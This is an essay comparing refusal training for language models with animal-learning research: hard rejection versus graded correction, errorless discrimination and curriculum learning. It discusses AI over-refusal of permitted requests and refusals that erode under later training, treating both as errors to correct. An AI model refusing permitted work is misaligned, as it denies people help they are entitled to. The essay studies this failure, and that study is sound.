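# Graded correction and hard rejection in training language models when to refuse

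## Refusal training and the vocabulary of behavior analysis

Refusal training teaches a language model which requests to answer in full, which to answer in part and which to decline. A developer writes a policy and then adjusts the model until its responses mostly follow it. The policy might, for example, allow a general explanation of how explosives work but forbid instructions for making a bomb. The refusal boundary is the line the policy sets between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and the model learns it imperfectly. One kind of error is over-refusal, in which the model declines a request the policy permits. Another is brittleness, in which a refusal holds for one wording of a request but fails for another, or disappears after later training on something unrelated.

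Boundary prompts are requests close to the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse, and models often get them slightly wrong. Hard rejection gives every wrong response the same penalty or zero reward, however close it came. Graded correction adjusts the feedback to how far the response was from acceptable, or shows the model a better response. Animal trainers face much the same choice, and behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that studies how consequences change what an organism does, has an established vocabulary for it.

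The two fields also share some history. *Reinforcement Could End Us* (2025), an essay on a blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), describes the analogy between reinforcement in animals and in AI as intentional, but calls its own version a "gross oversimplification". The University of Iowa's *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) goes further and credits the successes of reinforcement learning in driving and Go to a much more powerful form of the pigeon's simple associations. This shared history explains why the vocabulary fits, but it is weaker evidence that any particular finding about pigeons will hold for a model, since the finding may depend on something only pigeons have.

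### Three ways to train a refusal

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. An assistant's behavior, including refusal, comes from later training, and the methods differ in what the trainer has to supply.

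In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a finished response. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, given everything before it, and the training procedure changes the model's weights to make those tokens more probable. This calculation should cover only the response. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks calls including the user's message by far the most common mistake in empirical alignment research. It is a mistake because the model then also learns to write the user's requests. For refusals, the demonstrations pair prohibited requests with polite refusals and permitted ones with answers. The model makes no errors of its own during this training, and in that respect the method resembles the training Herbert Terrace arranged for pigeons in the 1960s.

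Reinforcement learning on sampled responses works from the model's own attempts. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each of them, and the update raises the probability of the responses that scored better than the rest and lowers the others. The simplest version, REINFORCE, changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i (r_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

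where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the $i$-th response, $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ the probability the model gives it, $r_i$ its score and $b_i$ a baseline. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, sampled eight responses at a time and used the mean score of the other seven as the baseline. Only differences between scores matter under this rule. If all eight responses earn the same score, nothing changes, and a good response that the model never happens to produce cannot earn anything.

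Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the older method that Lambert describes, developers use human comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which then scores responses during reinforcement learning. Direct methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. In its basic form, a pair records which response was better, but not why or by how much.

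### A pigeon at two keys

The procedure in *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli* illustrates most of the behavior-analytic terms. A pigeon faces two keys. At first the experimenters light up a full panel of 35 pixels under one key for eight seconds, and a peck at that key brings food. If the bird does nothing, it gets food anyway after the eight seconds. Once the bird pecks on 80% of trials, the experimenters stop giving free food. They then show two patterns of 13 lit pixels each, one resembling the letter Z and the other a Viking cross. Three of the birds get food only for pecking at the Z, and the other three only for pecking at the cross.

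Food that follows a peck and makes pecking more frequent is reinforcement. Pecking produces food when the bird pecks at one pattern, called S+, but not the other, called S−. A bird that pecks at S+ and leaves S− alone has learned a discrimination. Punishment is a consequence that makes the response before it *less* frequent. In a similar experiment, *Symmetry recognition by pigeons*, a peck at the wrong key triggered a beep and five seconds of darkness, and then the same trial was repeated as a correction trial. Reinforcement and punishment are defined by their effects on behavior, whatever the experimenter intended, so the darkness is a punisher only if it makes wrong pecks less frequent. If the experimenters then disconnect the feeder, so that even pecks at S+ produce no food, pecking declines. Both the procedure and the decline are called extinction.

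A bird that never pecks needs shaping first. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* gives the usual definition of shaping, the reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. The word goes back to B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". The trainer feeds the pigeon at first for turning toward the key, then only for stepping up to it, and then only for touching it. The trainer reinforces each approximation for a while and then stops, so shaping includes small amounts of extinction. The pixel experimenters also wrote that they "shaped" their birds, though giving free food at the end of each trial is a looser procedure.

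Even a well-trained discrimination produces errors. In *Neural correlates of appetitive extinction learning*, where the response was a movement of the beak, the eight pigeons responded on 71 to 88% of S+ trials and on 6 to 26% of S− trials. A refusal-trained model also has two error rates, the share of permitted prompts it declines and the share of prohibited prompts it answers. The pigeon study combined its two rates into a single measure, $d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where $z$ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. This separates how well a subject distinguishes the stimuli from how ready it is to respond at all. A hypothetical model that answers 88% of permitted prompts and 11% of prohibited ones has a $d'$ of about 2.4. A second model that answers 50% and 1% has a $d'$ of about 2.3. The second model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt no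 better than the first. It is only more reluctant to answer, which makes it look far safer when judged on prohibited prompts alone.

### One question about car thieves

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes a policy under which a model may answer a boundary prompt about the most effective strategies of car thieves with only a broad overview of commonly known methods. Suppose a model gives this overview, saying that thieves look for keys left in the car, tow vehicles away, or pick up the signal of a keyless fob, but also names the equipment for the last method and explains how to set it up. That answer is a near miss, a response that breaks the policy slightly.

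A trainer could respond to this answer in at least four ways. Under hard rejection, it scores zero, the same as a complete set of instructions would. A severity score might be 0.8, where 1 is full compliance and 0 is a serious violation. A stated reason could be that the details about the equipment and its setup go beyond a general overview. A corrected answer would keep the overview and replace those details with a general remark that thieves can exploit keyless entry.

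*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods along what it calls a compression spectrum. The spectrum runs from training on a full critique of the model's first attempt, together with a revised output, to training on a single number that summarizes the whole judgment. The severity score is at the compressed end, and hard rejection compresses the judgment further, to one bit. Early work on verbal feedback trained the model on the revised output and dropped the critique. Later work kept the critique as part of the model's input so that the model could learn how a criticism maps onto a correction.

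The loss of information directly affects the update. Suppose the model samples four responses to the car-thief question and the grader checks only for policy violations, so a flat refusal passes. The scores below are invented, and each "push" is the response's score minus the mean of the other three.

| Sampled response | Hard rejection: score | Push | Severity: score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
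| Flat refusal | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.60 |
| Near miss | 0 | −0.33 | 0.8 | +0.33 |
| Clearly too detailed | 0 | −0.33 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| Full instructions | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.73 |

Hard rejection pushes down the probability of the near miss exactly as strongly as that of the full instructions, and raises only the probability of refusing. If the model had sampled no refusal, all four responses would have scored zero and there would have been no update. Severity scores raise the probability of the near miss too, but the refusal still gains the most because a grader that scores only safety doesn't penalize refusing. Grading violations by severity doesn't change that. The safe-completion training of Yuan and colleagues instead multiplies the safety score by a helpfulness score.

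This formula takes only numbers, so it can't include the stated reason or the corrected answer. The corrected answer can instead serve as a demonstration in supervised fine-tuning, or as the chosen response in a preference pair, with the original as the rejected one. The reason can go into the model's input.

### From pigeon to model, and where the mapping strains

In the basic mapping, a prompt corresponds to the lit pattern, with permitted prompts as S+ and prohibited ones as S−, and answering corresponds to the peck. A score above the baseline acts like food, and a score below it acts like a punisher. The underlying picture of learning is also similar. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts that neither Edward Thorndike, who taught cats to escape from puzzle boxes, nor Skinner credited an animal's improvement to its own intelligence. In their view, consequences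 selected successful acts from the variants the animal happened to produce. REINFORCE can fairly be described the same way.

The car-thief question fits awkwardly with discrimination, however. The pigeon has to learn which pattern to peck, and almost any peck will do. Here the policy permits one answer and prohibits another to the same prompt, so the trainer has to bring the response into the right form, which is closer to shaping than to discrimination. Context can also change whether an answer is allowed. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model courteously refuses a user who states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information requested is general and otherwise allowed. Behavior analysis calls this kind of context a conditional discriminative stimulus, because it signals whether the usual relation between stimulus, response and consequence holds. *Machine Psychology*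 includes it among the elements of operant learning.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that a refusal is itself a response. A pigeon that leaves S− alone does nothing in particular, which it could already do before the experiment. A model has to write its refusal token by token, and training makes that text more probable just as it does any other text. Refusing can therefore generalize to new prompts, as answering can, and refusals can vary in quality, for example in whether they give a reason and an alternative. A closer animal parallel is the task in *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures*, where pigeons had to choose left after two of four stimuli and right after the other two, so both options were trained responses. Findings about *withholding* a response to S−, which make up much of the classic literature, need to be applied to refusal more cautiously.

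Food reinforces a peck only if the bird wants food, and behavior analysts treat deprivation as a further term in the arrangement, the establishing operation. The effect is large in rats. In the experiment described in *When is it Worth Working?*, rats earned all their water by classifying images. They did no trials when water was free, and they did more trials when the drops were small than when they were large. The REINFORCE formula has no term for satiety. The reward multiplies a gradient, so a larger reward gives a larger update however much reward came before. Frustration and the bird's dislike of going unfed have no obvious counterpart in the formula either, although animal findings explained by them might still carry over for some other reason.

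Pigeons and models also differ in when they learn. A pigeon keeps learning during the test, so it pecks less once pecking is no longer rewarded. A deployed model normally has fixed weights, so its refusals do not weaken however often they go unrewarded, and anything it picks up within a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Extinction like the pigeon's can happen to a model only during further training. This may be temporary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that continual learning would update the same weights that hold safety training, with nothing to separate the two, so a model that learned from its users could gradually lose its refusals.

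Finally, a language model can be given its policy in writing. Yuan and colleagues put the policy text into the prompt, recorded a model's reasoning and answer, and then used both as demonstrations for the original prompt without the policy. A model trained this way may handle a new case by applying a rule, whereas a pigeon has only its history with similar patterns. Human subjects are a better comparison here. In *Eye movements along the establishment of functional stimuli classes*, participants read on the screen, before they had pressed anything, that pressing the space bar would sometimes earn points and what the points were worth. If a model relies heavily on rules, similarity between prompts may be a poor guide to how refusals spread from one prompt to another.

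None of this settles which parallels hold, but at least one researcher, Schulz, has tested one by adapting an animal experiment to language models. The original experiment used pairs of dogs. One dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its "yoked" partner received the same shocks and had a panel that did nothing. Most yoked dogs later failed to learn an escape that the others learned easily. Schulz trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a two-step button game. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards regardless of its own answers. Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the optimizer, so that only the weights carried over, and trained both copies on a new task. Averaged over four versions of that task, the copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more of expected net reward than the yoked copies, and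 the copy with control gained more in all eight pairs.

This experiment is better controlled than the one with dogs in one respect, because the two copies start out identical. Differences between individual dogs were a standing objection to the original design. The experiment also shows the risk of borrowing a theory along with a procedure. Copies with no reward signal at all learned the new task about as fast as the yoked copies, so the difference between the yoked copies and those with control was mostly a benefit of having control. A later revision of the dog theory had proposed this, but the first version, learned helplessness, held that lack of control did damage. A button game with two letters is very different from refusals. Still, the animal literature contained two incompatible predictions, and only the experiment on models could show which one applied.

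### A rodent trainer's proposals

The most direct attempt to apply animal training to AI safety is *Alignment Fine-Tuning: Lessons from Operant Conditioning*, which a neuroscientist posted on LessWrong on 17 December 2025 under the pseudonym foodforthought. The neuroscientist has trained rats and mice for 20 years and wrote the post at the suggestion of alignment researcher Alex Turner. A primer published the day before explains the basics using the example of a bird that eats an orange-and-black butterfly, retches, and will not touch another even when hungry.

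The post makes six proposals in descending order of enthusiasm. The first is to train early. Just-weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations faster and more reliably than adults, so the post recommends that developers begin training on human feedback as soon as a model shows any identifiably good or bad behavior. This is probably the weakest parallel of the six. The author speculates that the rats learn faster because mammals have high neural plasticity while they depend on their parents, and a model has no such developmental program. Schulz found that a model's previous training changes how fast it learns later, but that finding concerned whether rewards had followed the model's answers, not the model's age.

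The second proposal is based on the dog trainer's clicker, which marks the exact moment of the right action. The model's trainer would mark the segment where a response went wrong, such as the sentence about equipment in the car-thief answer, instead of giving the whole response a thumbs-down. The third, "escape behaviors", is the closest of the six to graded correction. When a rat picks the wrong door, the trainer shows it which door had the treat and immediately repeats the trial. For a model, the author suggests re-dos, in which the model tries the same prompt again right after a penalty or resumes from just before its reasoning went wrong. The author also suggests supplying alternatives, where the trainer picks a better response from the model's ten most probable ones. This makes sense because the model is already closer to producing one of those responses than an ideal answer that someone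 else wrote.

The post gives no evidence for its further claim that a re-do would mainly update the weights responsible for the error. Existing methods already do part of what the author wants. Reinforcement learning on several samples compares good and bad responses to the same prompt, but the second attempt does not follow from the failure of the first.

The fourth and fifth proposals concern generalization. A dog that learns to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, so trainers vary everything irrelevant, and developers should vary prompts and settings in the same way. The opposite problem is generalizing too broadly, as when a bird gets sick from one monarch butterfly and then avoids all insects, which closely resembles over-refusal. Animal trainers correct this by presenting, in the same session, the cue that should produce the response and the most similar cue that should not,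 before the first lesson has become too strong. Unfortunately, the post's only comment on how to apply this to models is "This seems self-evident," although this proposal bears most directly on the refusal boundary.

The last proposal deals with extinction, as when a puppy that has learned not to jump up on people starts again because nobody at home enforces the rule. Under the proposal, if models come to learn from individual users, each adjustable weight would have three parts: a value fixed at release, a fast-changing term that soon decays, and a slow-changing term that decays very slowly. User feedback could then never fully override the original training.

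The post reports no experiments on models. The author acknowledges not being an AI researcher, having learned about current practice mainly from one workshop and one conference, and that some of the ideas may already be in wide use. The post also omits shaping, scalar reinforcement, and several other techniques that the author considered either already widely used or less promising, so it contains little about severity scores.

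Readers raised only one objection, which was factual. The first version of the post assumed that models keep updating their weights after release in response to individual users. A commenter replied that this was probably not true at present, though every lab was likely working on it. The author asked what else to call a model's persona drifting over long use, and the commenter answered that a persona can plausibly adapt within a single conversation. The author then corrected the post throughout and moved the ideas that depend on user-driven updates to the end of the list. None of the four comments discussed whether rats and models learn alike in other respects.

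## Learning a discrimination without errors

A trainer who relies on hard rejection needs the learner to make mistakes, because a penalty can only follow a wrong response. Mistakes are also necessary in Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence's influential theory of animal learning. In their theory, each rewarded response adds excitatory strength to the stimulus, each unrewarded response adds inhibitory strength, and the animal responds according to the difference. Both kinds of strength also spread to similar stimuli. A pigeon therefore has to peck at the unrewarded stimulus (S−) and go unfed before it can learn not to peck there. Krips's 1971 master's thesis, *'Errorless' Discrimination Learning and Transfer in the Mentally Retarded*, contrasts this theory with the work of Herbert Terrace, whose pigeons learned to tell red from green while hardly ever pecking at the wrong color.

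Terrace also believed that making errors changed the birds. If he was right, and if something similar held for models, developers would have a reason to prevent bad answers during training, for example with demonstrations, rather than penalize them afterward. His method has held up fairly well, but his conclusions about how errors affect the learner have mostly failed or survive only in a weaker form.

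### Red key, green key

In the usual procedure, the trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at a red key (S+) and later starts alternating it with an equally bright green key (S−) that never brings food. The bird pecks at green as well and stops only after many unrewarded pecks. Terrace (1963), in *Discrimination Learning With and Without "Errors"*, introduced S− early, while the birds were still new to pecking at red. It began as a dark key shown for five seconds, so the bird had little to peck at and little time to peck. He then gradually made the key brighter and left it on for longer, until it was fully lit green and stayed on for three minutes at a time (Robinson, Foster and Bridges, 1976, *Errorless learning in newborn chicks*). Handley, Hazel and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trial-and-error to errorless learning procedures in training pet dogs*, count 13 steps in brightness alone. By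 the end S+ and S− differed only in wavelength, and each new S− had been similar to one the bird had already left alone.

Early introduction and fading are separate changes, so Terrace crossed them to make four groups:

| When S− first appeared | At full brightness and duration | Dark and brief, then stepped up |
|---|---|---|
| During the first conditioning session | Early constant | Early progressive |
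| After weeks of pecking at S+ | Late constant | Late progressive |

Krips reports that the early progressive procedure produced errorless learning in all twelve cases. The other groups did worse. Early introduction worked better than late, and fading worked better than no fading. Over 28 sessions, birds trained the conventional way averaged more than 3,000 responses to S−, while errorless birds averaged about 25. Robinson and colleagues give the usual convention, which counts a bird as errorless if it makes 40 or fewer responses to S−.

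The effect of timing supports foodforthought's advice to introduce the most similar wrong cue early. A developer who trains a model for a long time to answer everything, and only then adds refusals at full difficulty, is training it the way the late constant pigeons were trained. The pigeon result shows that the order of training can matter even when the final discrimination is the same, though it doesn't show that this order will harm the model.

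### From color to line orientation

In a second study from 1963, Terrace moved pigeons from this easy discrimination to a harder one. The birds already pecked at red and left green alone. He superimposed a vertical line on the red key and a horizontal line on the green key, so that a bird could still go by color. Then he faded out the colors until only the lines remained, with vertical as S+ and horizontal as S−. When he left out the fading, or switched abruptly from colors to lines, the birds made errors.

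Krips adds that errors on the lines permanently impaired response latency, the time a bird takes to respond, even in birds that had learned red and green without errors. This resembles the brittleness that later training can cause in a refusal, although a change in latency is much milder than going back to pecking at S−.

Superimposing works because a cue the learner has already mastered prevents errors while it learns a new one. But while the colors are still visible, a bird that has learned nothing about the lines performs as well as one that has, so the trainer can't tell them apart until the colors are nearly gone. A model trained on prohibited requests in openly menacing language could likewise rely on the menacing language to decide when to refuse. It would appear to make no errors in training, and the problem would show only when a prohibited request was worded politely.

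### How reliable is fading?

Later researchers had trouble reproducing Terrace's result. Robinson and colleagues mention a failed attempt with monkeys and a 1975 experiment by John Karpicke and Eliot Hearst in which only 9 of 61 pigeons on the fading procedure learned the color discrimination errorlessly. In their own experiment, Robinson and colleagues trained nine newly hatched chicks to peck at red but not at green. For six of them, the green key started dark and brightened slightly after every fifth food delivery, through a dozen equal steps and then a series of smaller ones. The other three saw green at full brightness as soon as they had learned to peck. All six chicks in the fading group learned errorlessly and eventually went five sessions in a row without pecking at green. The other three made over five times as many errors.

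The experiment with chicks tested whether fading merely builds on what an animal already knows. An adult pigeon has learned that some things are worth pecking and others aren't, so it may already know to stop when a bright key goes dark. Newborn chicks have almost no such experience, and fading still worked on them. This doesn't quite settle the question, because the chicks saw a dark key for five seconds after every feeding while they were learning to peck. None of them pecked at it, but they could have learned that it went with no food. Such pauses do seem to matter. In another experiment, pigeons that had 30-second pauses between trials while learning to peck made fewer errors in later discrimination training than pigeons that had learned without pauses.

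Fading can even produce more errors than ordinary training. Krips taught 29 children with moderate intellectual disabilities to choose a drawing of a man over a drawing of a dog. For 19 of them, the drawing of the dog started dim and brightened in four phases over 100 trials. More children learned the task with fading than without it, but fading also seemed to produce more errors. Handley and colleagues got a similar result with pet dogs, which had to touch a blue or yellow circle with their noses. Dogs trained by fading in the wrong circle over five short sessions made errors on 41.6% of the test trials, compared with 36.0% for dogs trained by trial and error.

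Both of these experiments used far fewer steps than Terrace did, and Handley and colleagues suggest that smaller steps would have helped. Krips also describes how Moore and Goldiamond taught six preschoolers to match rotated triangles. The experimenters brightened the wrong choices in 17 steps, and children who had been guessing began to answer correctly as soon as the fading started. This result fits the idea that step size matters, but that idea remains a guess because the tasks and species differ so much. The children may also have been responding to brightness at that point rather than rotation.

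Handley and colleagues conclude from the dog experiment that errorless training works better. Three of the four dogs trained with fading reached the learning criterion, against one of the four trained by trial and error. But the groups differed most in how often the dogs made no choice at all, which happened on 22.8% of trials in the trial-and-error group and 3.2% in the fading group. When the dogs did choose, the fading group was right 57% of the time and the other group 53%, where guessing would give 50%. So neither group discriminated well over these first eight sessions, and the main benefit of fading was that the dogs kept trying. The fading group had also had 50 extra trials before the comparison began.

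A dog that stops choosing makes no errors, so error counts alone can't distinguish it from a dog that has learned the discrimination. If training by rejection does have a drawback of its own, a plausible one is that the learner stops choosing.

### The three by-products

Terrace found three behaviors only in the birds that learned with errors. They made "emotional" responses in the presence of S−, which Handley and colleagues describe as wing flapping and foot stamping. They responded faster to S+ than before, an effect called behavioral contrast. They also occasionally responded to S− in bursts. This last difference is partly a matter of definition, since a bird that pecks at S− in bursts soon exceeds the 40 errors allowed and no longer counts as errorless.

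Terrace also argued that S− becomes inhibitory when birds learn with errors, meaning that it pushes responding below the level an unfamiliar stimulus would produce. After errorless learning, he claimed, S− is neutral. He supported this with generalization gradients, the curves that show how responding changes as test stimuli move away from a trained one. If S− is inhibitory, the curve should dip at S− and rise on both sides. Terrace found this dip, along with peak shift, the movement of the strongest responding away from S−, only in birds that had made errors.

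This would be a convenient result for refusal training. Inhibition spreads to similar stimuli, so it is a plausible cause of over-refusal. If inhibition came from errors, a model that learned its refusals from demonstrations, without ever giving a bad answer and being penalized for it, should not refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Inhibition appears without errors

Two studies in 1975 overturned the claim about pigeons, both because of how Terrace had run his tests. He tested in extinction, and his errorless birds hardly pecked at any of the stimuli around S−. This created a floor effect, in which a curve near zero everywhere has no room to dip and so is flat whatever the bird has learned.

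In *Inhibitory Control and Errorless Discrimination Learning*, Karpicke and Hearst (1975) used Terrace's fading procedure to teach pigeons to peck at a white key and not at a red or green one. In the test they sometimes gave food for pecks at any color, so that the birds would peck at all of them to some degree and a dip at S− could show. Most of the errorless birds then pecked least at S−, a dip that Terrace had failed to find. A faulty replication is an unlikely explanation, because Terrace had supplied unpublished details of his procedure and commented on a draft. However, if only nine birds qualified as errorless, the sample was small.

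Rilling and colleagues (1975), in *Inhibitory stimulus control following errorless discrimination learning*, reproduced both results in one experiment. Their pigeons learned, with few errors, to peck at green and not at a vertical or horizontal line (S−). The researchers then tested them with lines at various tilts. One group earned food for pecking at any of the lines, a second earned food for pecking at the same lines on a green background, and a third saw the lines on green but got no food. Both groups that earned food pecked less at tilts near S−. The third group, tested as Terrace had tested his birds, gave a relatively flat curve. Control birds, which had earned food for pecking at green but had never learned a discrimination, pecked more at every tilt than the trained birds did. The line had thus become inhibitory, but the dip in pecking around S− was clear only in the tests that gave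 food.

The same problem exists in safety evaluation. Two models that refuse every prompt in a set of flagrantly harmful requests get the same score, even if one is much closer than the other to answering some of them. An evaluator could detect the difference by using harder prompts, or by measuring the probability of refusal instead of counting refusals.

Karpicke and Hearst concluded that a stimulus becomes inhibitory when it is paired with the absence of food, whether or not the bird ever pecks at it. So a pigeon apparently learns something about S− even if it ignores all eight presentations. This differs from REINFORCE with Schulz's baseline, under which a model learns nothing from a prohibited request if it refuses in all eight attempts, because every attempt gets the same score.

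Supervised fine-tuning on refusals is a better match for errorless training, but it does not prevent inhibition either. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes a refusal more probable makes answering less probable, and that change can carry over to similar prompts. Demonstrations may still cause less over-refusal than penalties do, but the pigeon experiments give little reason to expect this from errorlessness alone, and the mathematics gives none.

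### Aggression, frustration and contrast

Evidence against the claim about emotional responses appeared even earlier. In *Extinction-induced aggression during errorless discrimination learning*, Rilling and Caplan (1973) trained pigeons to peck at a green key and not at a dark one, gradually lengthening the dark periods over the first few sessions. A second, restrained pigeon sat within reach. Most of the birds learned the discrimination without errors, yet every one of them attacked the restrained pigeon during the dark periods more often than it had before training. The attacks did not decline over 45 sessions. When Rilling and Caplan stopped giving food during the green periods, the attacks during the dark periods almost disappeared. The loss of food after a period of plenty apparently provoked the attacks, and that loss happens in every discrimination of this kind, with or without errors.

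As Handley and colleagues point out, Rilling and Caplan had no comparison group that learned by trial and error, so errors might still have made the frustration worse. The dogs provide that comparison. Those trained with fading averaged 1.6 frustration-related responses per session, while those trained by trial and error averaged 8.8. The difference is large, but only eight of the 24 dogs recruited got through the preliminary stages, and the statistical test treats each session as an independent observation. The behaviors counted as frustration also include sitting, sniffing and moving away, which a dog does when it has merely lost interest. A weaker form of Terrace's claim is still tenable, that errors add to frustration that also has other causes.

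Terrace himself revised the account of behavioral contrast. In *On the nature of non-responding in discrimination learning with and without errors* (1974), he studied human subjects and found that the size of the contrast was not systematically related to the number of errors. It was related instead to what he called active non-responding. During S−, people who were learning with errors made a response that was incompatible with the rewarded one and opposite in direction. They did this most at the start of training, when their errors were falling fastest, and almost never by the end. Terrace interpreted this behavior as sparing them the frustration of responding without reward. By 1977, Rilling could cite a series of experiments in which the by-products also appeared after errorless training, though perhaps in a weaker form.

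Contrast, unlike frustration, might have a counterpart in the equations that train a model, depending on the baseline. Suppose a model answers every prompt, each answer to a permitted prompt scores 1, and the trainer subtracts a baseline equal to the average score over all prompts. If the training set holds only permitted prompts, the average is 1 and the answers get no reinforcement. If an equal number of prohibited prompts is added, and the model answers those too, for a score of 0, the average falls to 0.5 and each permitted answer gets a reinforcement of +0.5, although the answer is the same as before. Once the model learns to refuse the prohibited prompts, which also scores 1, the average returns to 1 and the extra reinforcement disappears.

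This would be contrast caused by errors, an explanation Terrace first proposed for pigeons and later gave up. It would not occur if the baseline were computed separately for each prompt, as Schulz did, because scores on prohibited prompts would not affect the baseline for permitted ones. A by-product of rejection in a model can therefore depend on how the training code computes the baseline, and be unrelated to what makes a pigeon peck faster.

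### What carries over to new stimuli and new rules

Much later, *Errorless learning of a conditional temporal discrimination* (Arantes and Machado, 2011) reported the experiment closest to refusal training. Both options in its task were trained responses, as answering and refusing are for a model. Pigeons earned food by pecking a red key on the left after a two-second signal and a green key on the right after a ten-second signal. The group trained with an errorless procedure made significantly fewer errors than the group that learned by trial and error.

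Arantes and Machado then gave both groups three tests. In the first, the signals lasted between two and ten seconds, and the birds had to judge which trained duration each one resembled. These signals are analogous to boundary prompts, and the two groups responded to them similarly. In the second test, a delay of 1 to 16 seconds separated the signal from the choice. The delay seemed to disrupt the errorless group less, but only after long signals. In the third, the experimenters swapped the correct keys, and both groups relearned the task about equally well. Overall, errorless training led to fewer errors during learning and perhaps slightly more resistance to disruption, but the birds placed the boundary in about the same position as those trained by trial and error.

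Other studies are less favorable. Handley and colleagues cite an experiment in which 30 students learned a route through a paper maze, either from instructions or by trial and error. The instructed students made fewer mistakes, but the others completed a new maze significantly faster. Trials with autistic learners have also given mixed results. Instruction is not the same as fading, and the tasks in these studies differ, so the maze result is only tentative evidence that preventing errors can also prevent useful learning.

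With pigeons, the clearest drawback of errorless training appears when the stimuli are reversed. Marsh and Johnson (1968), in *Discrimination reversal following learning without "errors"*, trained birds by Terrace's procedure and then switched the stimuli, so that the old S− now brought food. Most of the errorless birds never pecked the old S− in five days, so they could not discover the change. *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning*, a smaller study from 1976, found much less of a problem. Birds trained early with fading mostly reversed at about the same rate as birds trained late without it, and only one of them took substantially longer. But each group had only three birds, and one of the fading birds had made errors in the original training, so the study can't overturn the earlier result.

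Arantes and Machado's pigeons probably had no special trouble with the reversal because of the task. They had to choose one of two keys, so a bird that stuck to the old rule got no food and had an obvious alternative to try. Marsh and Johnson's birds, by contrast, could ignore the old S− indefinitely. Errorless learning does not make a discrimination immune to a change in reward, since Terrace (1969), in *Extinction of a discriminative operant following discrimination learning with and without errors*, found that it could break down once food stopped altogether.

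The failure to reverse is the finding in this literature with the most direct counterpart in a language model. Suppose a developer decides that a model should now answer a whole category of medical questions that it learned from demonstrations to refuse. If the model refuses in every sample, reinforcement learning has no answer to reward, whether or not the scores are graded. Unlike Marsh and Johnson, the developer can show the model an acceptable answer.

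## Teaching neural networks easy cases before hard ones

Fading prevents early errors almost by definition, because it makes the early trials easy. A trainer needs to know whether the learner ends up better at the final, difficult discrimination. Machine-learning researchers study the same question as curriculum learning, the practice of presenting training examples in order from easy to hard. Their networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces error. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, point out that animal training often fails entirely without an easy-to-hard sequence, while large studies of standard networks have found minimal benefits. They explain this difference by proposing that order helps only with certain kinds of task, and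 experiments on people suggest the same.

### What fading teaches people

The experiments are from Pashler and Mozer (2013), *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, which distinguishes two procedures called fading. A trainer can add an easy cue of a different kind and then remove it, as Terrace did with his colors and lines, or exaggerate the relevant difference and then shrink it. Pashler and Mozer tested the second on university students.

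In the first experiment, the students judged whether a tone lasted more or less than half a second. One group practiced only on tones of 470 and 530 milliseconds. The other, the fading group, began with 400 and 600, and a program narrowed the gap after three correct answers in a row and widened it after each mistake. On a final test at 470 and 530 milliseconds, the fading group scored 67.8% and the group that had practiced only on those tones scored 66.1%, a difference well within chance. Two experiments on the length of lines also found no benefit from fading.

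Next, the students sorted cartoon demons into "Old World" and "New World" kinds. Only the height of the horns separated the two, but the size of the eyes, the lightness of the head and the presence of a nose varied at random. Students who practiced on the hard version throughout scored 49.0% on the test, which is no better than guessing, while the fading group scored 69.0%. When Pashler and Mozer made the final difference in horn height two and a half times larger, the scores were 67.1% and 97.8%. The advantage of fading disappeared when they repeated the first demon experiment but told everyone halfway through training that horn height was the feature that mattered.

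So fading apparently helped the students find the relevant feature but did little to help them judge it finely. Prompts to a language model are much more like the demons than the tones, because they vary in topic, length, tone and many other features that don't affect whether the policy permits an answer. This is a reason to expect fading to help with refusals. But a model that has the policy in writing is like the students who knew about the horns, so fading may add little.

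The last experiment used the saturation of the demon's color, a feature that is hard to put into words. Fading helped again (60.9% against 51.0%), but the fading group's score fell from 68.2% to 57.1% over the four test blocks, when students got no feedback.

### A student network with many irrelevant inputs

Saglietti and colleagues reproduced the dependence on irrelevant features in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A "teacher" network labels each input $x$ with the sign of a weighted sum of its features, and a "student" network of the same form is trained to match the labels. The teacher's weights are zero for half of the features, so the student has to learn to ignore them. These irrelevant features are zero in easy examples and vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

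Each update to the student's weights is proportional to the input, so an easy example doesn't change the irrelevant weights, whereas a hard one adds noise to them. When the student saw each example once, starting with easy examples gave the best results, followed by random order and then starting with hard examples. The gain was mostly in speed, with little effect on final accuracy. There was no gain when all inputs were relevant, which matches the result for the students and their tones. With large initial weights, starting with hard examples could be the best order. A language model about to learn refusals doesn't start from small random weights either, so starting with easy examples may not be best for it.

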